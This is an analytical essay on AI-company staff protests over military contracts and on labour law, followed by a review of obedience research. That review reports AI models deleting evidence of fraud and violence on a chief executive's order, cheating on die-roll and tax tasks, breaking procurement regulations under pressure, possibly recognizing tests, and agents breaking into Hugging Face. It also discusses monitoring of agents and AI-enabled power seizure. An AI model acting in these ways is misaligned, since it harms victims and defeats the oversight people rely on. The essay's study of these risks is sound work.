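OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in five days. Protests by employees against what their company builds have a longer history and have been less successful. Those at Google are among the best documented, because its staff have protested against military contracts since 2018.

### Project Maven and the pledge it won

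In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help choose targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), managers resisted at first and then decided not to renew the contract. Google also published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

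That October Google dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so staff objections were at most part of the reason.

Giving way on Maven cost Google little money. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although managers hoped for much more. The pledge did little to bind Google's executives, who wrote it and could change it whenever they liked.

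In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people within days and, by the organizers' count, about 50 in all. It said they had all taken part in the disruption, which some denied. The next month about 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to give up military work. According to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*, they made up about 5% of the laboratory's staff.

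In February 2025 Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, argued that the world had changed and that American technology companies had a duty to help defend their country. He later told staff that nothing about the principles had changed, according to Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Under the new version, Google judges whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the events that followed, objects that a principle has to bind a company in advance, which a promise to judge each case as it arises doesn't do.

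### The Pentagon contract of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

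Turner wanted Google to refuse as well. He doubted that a petition, a strike or even a mass resignation of engineers would move Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. He thought that a company's AI work is driven by a few people who are very hard to replace, so a hundred ordinary research engineers could leave without much effect, but ten of the right people, or even one, might be enough. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who co-led work on its Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

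Turner collected about 250 signatures from colleagues asking Dean to act. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms, with a review body appointed by the chief scientist. Executives could have overruled this body, but the AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report. Turner had lunch with Dean in March and won't say what they discussed. In April Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, and Turner says he never received an assessment.

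On 27 April more than 560 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* reports that two-fifths of them worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud business, and that more than 18 were principals, directors or vice-presidents. They argued that Google could not monitor what the military did with its models on classified networks. Google signed a classified agreement hours later the same day, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). By early May about 1,000 people had signed the letter, too late to affect the agreement.

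Google has agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. The agreement advises against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto what the Pentagon does. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that got in the government's way. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the armed forces.

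In May some of DeepMind's London staff asked Google to recognize two unions to represent about 1,000 people. According to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), they wanted an end to American and Israeli military use of Google's AI, the return of the 2018 pledge, an independent ethics body, and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. The union reported 98% support, but only its own members at DeepMind had voted. Google replied that the request was at a very early stage.

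### Why the same method achieved less

Google now stood to lose much more by refusing the Pentagon. The Pentagon's deals with AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. If losing one leading researcher costs Google $30 million, seven resignations would cost more than the whole contract. If only the contract had been at stake, Pichai might have given way to a small group. But he had seen what happened to Anthropic, and Google sells much more to the government than one contract. The game based on Hirschman's theory implies that the Pentagon had made him more likely to ignore a protest, even from people he wanted to keep. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so Google could also say it was doing the same as its rivals.

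The protest was also smaller relative to the company. The 4,000 people who signed in 2018 were nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 employed by Google's parent company. The 1,000 who signed in 2026 were about 0.5% of roughly 190,000. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that organizing had become harder because Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Many employees reportedly did not know about the contract because Google never announced it to them. Current and former staff also thought that layoffs and the prospect of AI replacing engineers had weakened their position.

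It was also easier for staff to withhold their labour from Maven, because it was a separate project that engineers could refuse to work on. The 2026 contract covers Gemini, a general-purpose model that Google was building anyway, so very few people have to agree to do anything specifically for the Pentagon. Other staff could withhold labour from the contract only by stopping work on Gemini itself. The London campaign proposed "research strikes" of this kind. Staff also cannot see how the military uses the model on classified networks, so they have little to disclose.

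The April signers appealed to Google's reputation and to its leaders' record of good decisions. The passages newspapers quoted contain no threat to resign, whereas OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign when they had other jobs waiting.

The older protest did have one lasting effect. Some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, according to a March 2026 New York Times report that Turner quotes. They also worried because some of its researchers, including Dean, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A company that has once given way to its staff may look like an unreliable supplier, although the Pentagon signed with Google anyway. Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Turner credits the company for this, but there is no evidence that the protests caused it.

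Turner resigned after the contract, and a Google director followed in June, according to Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). In October two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left over the military work. In Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which quotes a BBC report, an anonymous employee predicts that the company could replace such people from "a pipeline of people at the start of the careers". Google told the BBC that it reviews these contracts consistently and protects employees who raise concerns.

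Dean left in August, on the day Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of DeepMind to become its chairman. Turner thinks Dean kept his pledge by leaving, but acknowledges that no public evidence connects his departure with the contract. The title of Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, suggests other troubles at DeepMind. Even if the contract was Dean's reason, he left three months after Google signed it. Pichai reportedly tried to keep him, which suggests Turner was right about how much the company valued him, but a threat to leave could have affected the decision only before April.

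### Letters that crossed company lines

In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI wrote a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They thought the government was exploiting each company's fear that a rival would accept its terms, and they asked their employers to refuse those terms together. Neither chief executive signed it. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reports that OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the letter drew attention.

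OpenAI's agreement set off a larger backlash than Google's did two months later. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Sam Altman apologized for a deal he called "opportunistic and sloppy" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's terms on domestic surveillance were stricter than Google's, though OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. The backlash may therefore have won stricter terms, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that was due to staff and how much to customers.

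The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half (533) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. This time executives signed too, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as signers. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company.

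These executives gave up little by signing. In February the staff had asked their employers to turn down a powerful customer, but in July they asked the government to develop the means of slowing down, a request that did not oblige any company to slow down. Amodei's signature is evidence that he agreed with the letter, but not that his staff had changed his mind. It may still help them, because they can remind him that he signed.

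Anthropic and OpenAI later paused some testing and releases of their models. According to Grande (2026), their leaders said at the end of November that the pauses were voluntary and involved models that had not met their safety standards. OpenAI's executives had a reason for caution even without a letter, because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Staff may have influenced the pauses, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they did.

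### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects more than strikes. It covers "concerted activity", which normally means two or more employees acting together over their pay or working conditions, for example by discussing a demand or circulating a petition. Staff who object to what their company sells have much weaker protection, for several reasons:

- **The subject has to be their work.** A researcher who protests about understaffing on her safety team is probably covered, but one who protests about a contract with the Pentagon probably isn't.
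- **Attacks on the product can forfeit protection.** In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station in North Carolina dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. A researcher who publicly calls her company's model dangerous may run the same risk.
- **Supervisors and managers are outside the Act.** The most senior researchers, whom Turner thought mattered most, may therefore have no protection at all.
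- **An employer can hire permanent replacements** when people strike lawfully over working conditions, under the *Mackay* rule.

An employee might argue that human extinction would make her working conditions worse. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that this argument would succeed, because the law covers only harm that affects working conditions more than it affects everything else.

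### The case for organizing

Alexander argued in November 2026 that AI researchers should organize anyway, because they barely need the law's help. Labour disputes are hardest for workers when the employer could replace everyone who takes part. Few people can do leading AI research, so he thinks a company would rather negotiate with a dozen of its best researchers than lose them. Two employees would be enough to start an informal group, which could call itself a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

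Such a group could choose demands that also concern working conditions, such as protection for whistle-blowers, staffing of safety teams, or the automation of the researchers' own jobs. Members who went on strike over anything else would lose their protection against dismissal, but Alexander thinks firing dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each would be too costly and embarrassing. A group that could expose a broken promise might also make executives' promises more believable, which would help a company that meant to keep them.

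Alexander also thinks that staff at different companies could make agreements their employers cannot. Suppose OpenAI's executives want to adopt a design that is harder to monitor, because they expect Anthropic to adopt it first. Staff at each company could promise to strike if their own employer went ahead. Executives who would rather wait could then do so without fearing that the other company would go first. Companies that made such an agreement themselves might break competition law, which exempts some agreements among workers. But that exemption doesn't cover workers who combine with employers, so the arrangement would be legally risky if executives had quietly encouraged it. Alexander admits that his example may be on the border of what is legal, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead.

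The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is trying to help people who stay in their jobs. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026. A New York Times report in The Irish Times describes its aim as helping workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". By November, according to Alexander, it was supporting interested employees and studying other ways to organize. Neither account gives the number of members or mentions a company that has negotiated with it.

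Alexander is probably right that the companies would hate to lose these people, but a company that believes it is in a race may lose far more by slowing down than by replacing a dozen researchers. A strike at one company would therefore be most likely to fail on the demands that matter most. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October suggests that a company is willing to dismiss a few critics, though Alexander could reply that losing dozens would be harder. Researchers may also disagree with each other. Those who want to go faster could use the same leverage, as OpenAI's staff did when they defeated a board that was trying to hold Altman to account.

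It is hard to tell how many researchers would join. One organizer of Google's April letter claimed "almost total consensus" within DeepMind against the military programme. But two-fifths of its 560 signatures is about 225, or roughly 6% of a laboratory that had about 4,000 staff in 2024. The rest may have agreed but been afraid to sign, not heard of the letter, or disagreed, and a petition cannot show which. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would be much better evidence.

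### The case for quitting in public

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that his colleagues in the industry sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that many executives express more fear in private than to the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind soon made similar statements, and members of Congress from both parties called for investigations or regulation.

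Altman told staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him. The Irish Times reported that employees had been urging executives to pause. Coxon probably affected the timing, since he made private worries public and gave colleagues an occasion to speak. But Amodei had signed the July letter before Coxon left, and the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people at several companies. Neither Altman nor Amodei is reported to have said that Coxon or the staff changed his mind.

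Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks resignations might work because companies are afraid that staff will conclude they are working for the villains, which would make it harder to keep and recruit people. He urges staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out. He also asks Anthropic's employees to press the company over a draft federal bill it had circulated, which would have limited the states' power to regulate AI. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill after critics attacked it online, so outsiders deserve at least some of the credit.

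An employee can resign only once, and afterwards she no longer sees what the company is doing. If the most worried people leave, those who remain will be less likely to object, as happened at OpenAI in 2024. An employee who resigns may also be less free to speak than she expects. Liguori told the BBC that her contract with Google forbids her from ever criticizing the company, though she spoke anyway. Coxon's resignation attracted unusual attention. The director who left Google in June also made headlines, but Google kept its contract.

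Alexander's contacts suggest that staff threaten to resign unless they get something specific, before actually resigning. The threat gives the executive a reason to concede, which a resignation does not. The contacts also refer people to Psst, a nonprofit that offers legal advice to technology workers. Its lawyers can warn would-be whistle-blowers about common mistakes, such as complaining internally and then leaking the same complaint, which makes the source easy to identify.

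Alexander wants staff to act soon because AI systems could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. If he is right, what they ask for matters as much as when they ask, because an executive who expects to need them for only another year or two can promise a great deal and drop the promises later, as Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Staff would be safer asking for commitments that others could enforce after they had gone, such as a contractual right for evaluators to publish, or terms that the company could not change without its board's approval.

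## Experiments on whether people and AI systems carry out wrongful instructions

Google's protesters signed their letters together, partly because it is hard to object alone. The psychologist Stanley Milgram measured how much it matters whether others object too, in experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. Researchers have since given wrongful orders to AI systems, and one study compared them directly with people.

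### Orders to give electric shocks

In Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), each participant played a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the participant did not know this. When a participant hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. The labels on the shock machine ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and 26 of the 40 participants obeyed to the end.

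Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, with 20 or 40 people in each. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them and found that 43.6% of 740 participants went all the way to 450 volts. The rate depended heavily on the situation:

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Teacher alone, learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse first | 4 of 40 |
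| Two other teachers press the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Another teacher works the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves after giving the order | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

In some versions, the real participant was joined by two actors posing as fellow teachers. When both actors refused to continue, the experimenter urged the participant to carry on without them, but 36 of 40 participants eventually refused too. Milgram (1965) concluded in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* that the actors had freed participants to do what they already thought right. Obedient companions made little difference: 29 of 40 participants obeyed fully with them and 25 of 40 without them, a gap that could be due to chance.

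Refusal probably spread so easily because many people who obeyed alone were unhappy about it. The actors gave them an example to follow and showed them that the experimenter could only insist. An executive can dismiss people. If the heater firm's chief executive sacks the test manager on the day she refuses to sign the safety record, her colleagues learn that they can refuse, but also that they could lose their jobs for it. Milgram's result is good evidence that refusal spreads when others can see it and the first people to refuse go unpunished, but he did not test what happens after a dismissal. An executive can also ask people one at a time, so that nobody sees anyone else refuse.

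The version closest to most jobs is the one in which someone else worked the switch and the participant only read out the questions. Nearly everyone went along to the end. The clerk who books the heater firm's lorries is in a similar position, because she never handles a heater. Few participants wanted to hurt the learner, since only one in 40 reached the maximum when they chose the voltage themselves.

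People can be just as obedient at work. In a test reported by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling in 1966, a stranger who claimed to be a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses. He asked each of them to give a patient an overdose of a drug, invented for the test, that was not on the hospital's approved list, and promised to sign for it later. The hospital's rules forbade this, but 21 of the nurses were ready to do it.

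Some participants in Milgram's experiments may have guessed that the shocks were fake, and Haslam and colleagues note that researchers who searched his archive found troubling differences between his public account and what he did. Some recent versions stop at 150 volts, so their obedience rates are not comparable with his. In a Polish experiment reported in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found that 36 of 40 participants who only tested the learner went to 150 volts. Their results partly supported the idea that people who first taught the learner would obey less. Researchers could check the effect of a supporting group with the method described in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, which uses real shocks and no deception.

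### Orders to cheat, given to people and to machines

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied the people who give orders as well as those who carry them out. In their main task, a participant sees ten rolls of a die, reports each result, and earns one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on. The rolls shown earned 35 cents if reported honestly, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

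In the first two experiments, about 1,400 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple machine do it. The share who stayed honest depended on how they instructed the machine:

- 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.
- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number, such as "report a one as a six".
- About 50% were honest when they chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on.
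- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

People who turn a dial towards profit leave the machine to work out how to cheat and can tell themselves they never asked for it, whereas people who write a rule have to spell out the lie. The dial probably exaggerates the effect, because only the most accurate of its seven settings counted as honest, so anyone who chose the middle counted as a partial cheat. Even so, an executive who tells an AI system to hit a profit target is much closer to turning the dial than to writing the rule.

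Another 390 people then wrote instructions in ordinary English, one set for a human agent and one for a machine. About a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more. A further 975 people received the instructions and could earn up to 50 cents by doing what the writer wanted, so refusing could cost them money. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, received the same instructions.

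People and GPT-4 almost always followed honest instructions. They differed when the writer wanted as much cheating as possible. The researchers also ran a version in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of whatever they declared going to the Red Cross. A summary of the study, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, gives these rates of full compliance with fully dishonest instructions:

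| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

The working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues breaks down the tax results further. When the instruction was to declare nothing, 35% of the human agents declared the whole income anyway, and the machine did so in 35% of its answers. Another 39% of the people declared part of the income, while the machine did so in only 4% of its answers. Much of the human resistance therefore consisted of cheating less than instructed, as staff who dislike an order often do.

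The researchers then added warnings, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting the rolls, either in the system's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of the instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. Every warning made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models still cheated more often than not, unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's message. An executive who wants to cheat is unlikely to add that ban himself, so someone else would have to control the software that adds it.

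In a supplementary study, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This fits the optimal dissent model's prediction that executives will choose subordinates who restrain them less.

### AI agents in simulated companies

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a more serious wrong than cheating over a few cents. AI models were assigned to monitor messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to protect the bank's profits and obey its chief executive. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud and plans to tell the authorities. He goes to meet the chief executive, then writes that he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the AI that he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and orders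 it to delete the employee's messages.

Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of 16 models:

| Runs in which the model deleted evidence | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Nova 2 Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 Nemotron, Mistral Large, GPT-4.1, Grok 3, GLM 4.7 |
| 9 | DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro |
| 7 | Llama 3.3 |
| 5 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Grok 4 |
| 0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-5.2 |

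In 85 of the 105 runs that ended in deletion, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the fraud or the violence. Among the models that never complied, GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time, Claude Sonnet 4 did so three times and o3 twice, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined without trying to get help.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve models as a firm's purchasing assistant and told them about an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000. Suppliers with the right certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. Before anyone in the firm applied pressure, the models chose a certified supplier in 43.5% to 89.5% of trials. When the regulation appeared as a plain requirement with no mention of a fine, nearly all of them chose a certified supplier every time. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine made several models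 comply less often, apparently because they treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%.

The researchers then added orders from above, using milder wording that described the regulation without commanding anything. When a manager had given general permission to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of cutting costs lowered compliance further, to between 0% and 4% in five of the models. The milder wording may have led some models to treat the regulation as optional, so these results are weaker evidence of knowing disobedience than the bank scenario.

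News about other firms also changed the results. After the models were told that another company had paid a fine, compliance rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. This only loosely resembles Milgram's experiment in which fellow teachers refused, because the news was about a penalty, not a colleague's refusal. None of these studies tested whether an AI system refuses more often after it sees another refuse.

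An instruction to obey the law whatever users asked helped some models much more than others. When employees pressured the models, the instruction raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and by 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. In 96% of violations, the system's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so someone who read the records would usually have noticed the problem.

### The rules that developers publish

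Developers also publish rules about what their systems should refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is close to Sharp's, and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has traditionally needed. Claude may decline an order, but the constitution asks it, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, as OceanGate's former director did. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules above the instructions of firms that use its models, and those firms' instructions above their users'. The heater firm's chief executive cannot rewrite either document, though he can buy a system from someone else. An AI company's chief executive runs the firm that writes the rules, and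 that firm can change them, as Google changed its principles on weapons.

### Assent from an AI system

The experiments with people involved much smaller stakes than a job does. The human agents in the cheating study gave up less than a dollar by refusing and had no boss who could dismiss them. Staff with a salary to lose would probably obey more often, as Hofling's nurses did, which would narrow the gap between people and machines, though colleagues may also refuse together, which would widen it. Nobody tested the bank scenario on people, so it cannot show that they would have behaved better than the 12 models that deleted evidence.

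The results for AI systems also go out of date quickly, because developers soon replace the models. GPT-4.1 always deleted the evidence, while GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, never did. But Gemini 3 Pro did little better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models are not always more likely to refuse. A model can also respond very differently to different wrongs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed nearly every instruction to cheat for a few cents but never agreed to hide the violence at the bank.

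A system may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Rivasseau asked the four models that always refused whether they were in a test or in real use. Claude Sonnet 4 always answered that it was in a test, and GPT-5.2 did so seven times in ten. The question may have given them the idea, so he could not tell whether the models would have refused a real chief executive. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI may have trained their models on similar scenarios.

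With those limits, the evidence suggests that whether an AI system carries out an order depends mainly on which system the executive uses and who writes its instructions. An executive can widen or narrow a person's zone of indifference by how he treats her, but a system's training and instructions determine its zone. If one system refuses an order, he may be able to switch to another faster than he could find a new test manager. A system that refuses half the time is also a weak safeguard, because an executive who wants evidence destroyed needs it to comply only once.

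Copies of one model will probably respond to an order in much the same way. If the heater firm relied on one model to keep its safety records, every copy might refuse to falsify them, which could be a more complete refusal than any walkout, or none might refuse. Milgram's participants found it much easier to refuse after seeing others do so, and a test manager who learned that the system had declined to sign might likewise be readier to decline. Nobody has tested whether a machine's refusal has that effect, and she would have to see the records, which the chief executive may control.

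## AI doing the company's work: arguments and data on staff power

An executive with an obedient AI system still needs it to do the work well. Several researchers expect AI systems to do most kinds of work well, and they argue that leaders will then no longer have to win people's cooperation.

### From fifty people to five

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the argument to governments. Anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed soldiers and officials to help, or at least to stand aside. The three think a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could also build systems with secret loyalties, or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

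Hadshar makes a broader case in *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs something that large has to convince the people doing the work that it is at least acceptable. A small group with enough AI systems could do work on that scale without having to convince a workforce.

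Applied to a firm, the argument has five premises:

1. Large undertakings need many people, and some of them may refuse.
2. AI systems will be able to do most of these people's work.
3. The systems will carry out orders that some of the people would have refused.
4. A few executives will control the systems.
5. Nothing else will restrain those executives as much as their staff did.

Suppose an order needs the help of fifty people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all fifty agree is about 0.5%. If AI systems do the work of 45 of them, the chance that the other five all agree is 59%.

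But if the executive keeps all fifty posts and can replace anyone who refuses with one other person, who is equally likely to refuse, he gets his way about 61% of the time. Being able to replace people therefore helps him as much as no longer needing them. In practice people influence each other and executives choose whom to ask, so these figures are only illustrative. They do suggest that AI would change less than the argument implies in firms whose staff are already easy to replace.

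Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without supposing that anyone plans to seize power. They argue that economies and states serve people because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without them. They think this need for people matters more than it seems to, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In their account, executives adopt AI because their rivals do, and those who insist on close human oversight lose business. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes firms more dependent on AI.

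Davidson and colleagues worry that a few people at the top could gain power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to the AI systems themselves, which may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee.

### Why the claim is stronger for states

A state needs people to pay taxes, serve in its army and run its offices. According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse its orders or let someone else overthrow it. AI could weaken both restraints, and companies that own AI systems could replace workers as the main source of tax. Lipsitz and Kritzer's point about rulers who need nothing from the people they harm would then apply to most citizens.

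If soldiers no longer refuse orders, there may be no higher authority left to stop a government, but a firm still answers to the state. Even if every employee of the heater firm were replaceable, a court could stop the sale of its heaters, and the firm would still rely on the state to protect its property and enforce its contracts. The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion about executives than about governments. Executives with replaceable staff could do more of what the law and their boards allow, and could more easily hide anything else they did.

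This difference would shrink if a company's systems ran much of the government. 80,000 Hours imagines a council that oversees American AI development while relying on one AI company's systems for its security, economic forecasts and advice. In this scenario, the company's executives get their way without openly defying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues add that business and government have always influenced each other. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to shape the law and public opinion.

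All of this depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they assume uninterrupted progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that progress could stall, for example if computing power or electricity runs short, although the company thinks this unlikely. Forecasts also change with how the question is asked. A survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours gave an even chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but that every occupation could be automated only by 2116.

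### Objections and replies

Some tasks will still need people, at least for a while. Anthropic describes the effect with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI made 90% of a project's work 100 times faster, the project would go about nine times faster, and the remaining 10% would take up more than nine-tenths of the time. The people doing that part would be a bottleneck, like the software testers described earlier. At Anthropic, human code review is already one bottleneck.

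But bottlenecks move as AI takes over more tasks. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code, and estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. An executive also has to win over only the people at the bottleneck, and he may have picked them himself, as Shell and Bell picked their supervisors.

A second objection is that an executive who stops depending on staff becomes dependent on suppliers of models and computing power. Citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, overtook its monthly spending on personnel, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. Another firm that used Claude as heavily would pay its supplier more than its staff, and the supplier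 could cut off all that work at once.

Competition weakens this leverage. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site, cites figures from Ramp, a company credit card provider, showing that AI prices fell by an average of just over 21% in six weeks. A supplier can still refuse a whole category of work, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted to use its models without limits. But the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals, just as an employer can replace an engineer who refuses a job if other engineers are willing to do it.

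Customers can also leave. According to Ramp, the share of its American business customers that paid for Anthropic's products rose from about 20% at the start of 2026 to 44.8% in November. It passed the share paying for OpenAI's products in April. Ramp's customers include many technology firms, so they do not represent the whole economy, but the figures show that buyers can switch quickly. A few customers have much more influence than the rest, because 1% of firms provide 80% of the two companies' revenue from this group.

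Kulveit and colleagues reply that customers get most of their money by working. Pay accounts for around 60% of American national income, so if AI replaced most workers, consumers would have less to spend and firms would have less reason to please them. Replacing most workers could take decades, and one firm's executives cannot do it alone. For now, customers are a limited check on executives because they cannot see much of what executives do, such as skipping safety tests.

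AI may also help staff monitor executives. Unlike spoken conversations, instructions to an AI system are usually recorded, and an employee could use another system to search thousands of records for suspicious instructions. At Anthropic, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, software checks every action on the company's most-used internal platform for AI agents before the agent carries it out. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them.

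Such software could in principle expose an executive's improper order, but it is meant to catch agents that misbehave, so an agent that faithfully carried out a bad order might not set it off. The executive may also decide who can read the records. Outside evaluators are harder for an executive to intimidate. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give several organizations access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators wouldn't lose their jobs by objecting, although Anthropic volunteered for the arrangement and could presumably end it.

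### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By September the figure had passed 90%, according to Rai. The May figure may be slightly too low, because the company could not always tell which lines Claude had written and counted lines produced by other software as not Claude's.

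These figures measure who wrote the code. Engineers still decided what they wanted and reviewed the results. An engineer who refuses to write code now withholds very little work, but may still delay a change by refusing to approve it.

Anthropic's research has not sped up as much as its code output. Its average engineer added more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet the company said in August that its research was significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia. METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

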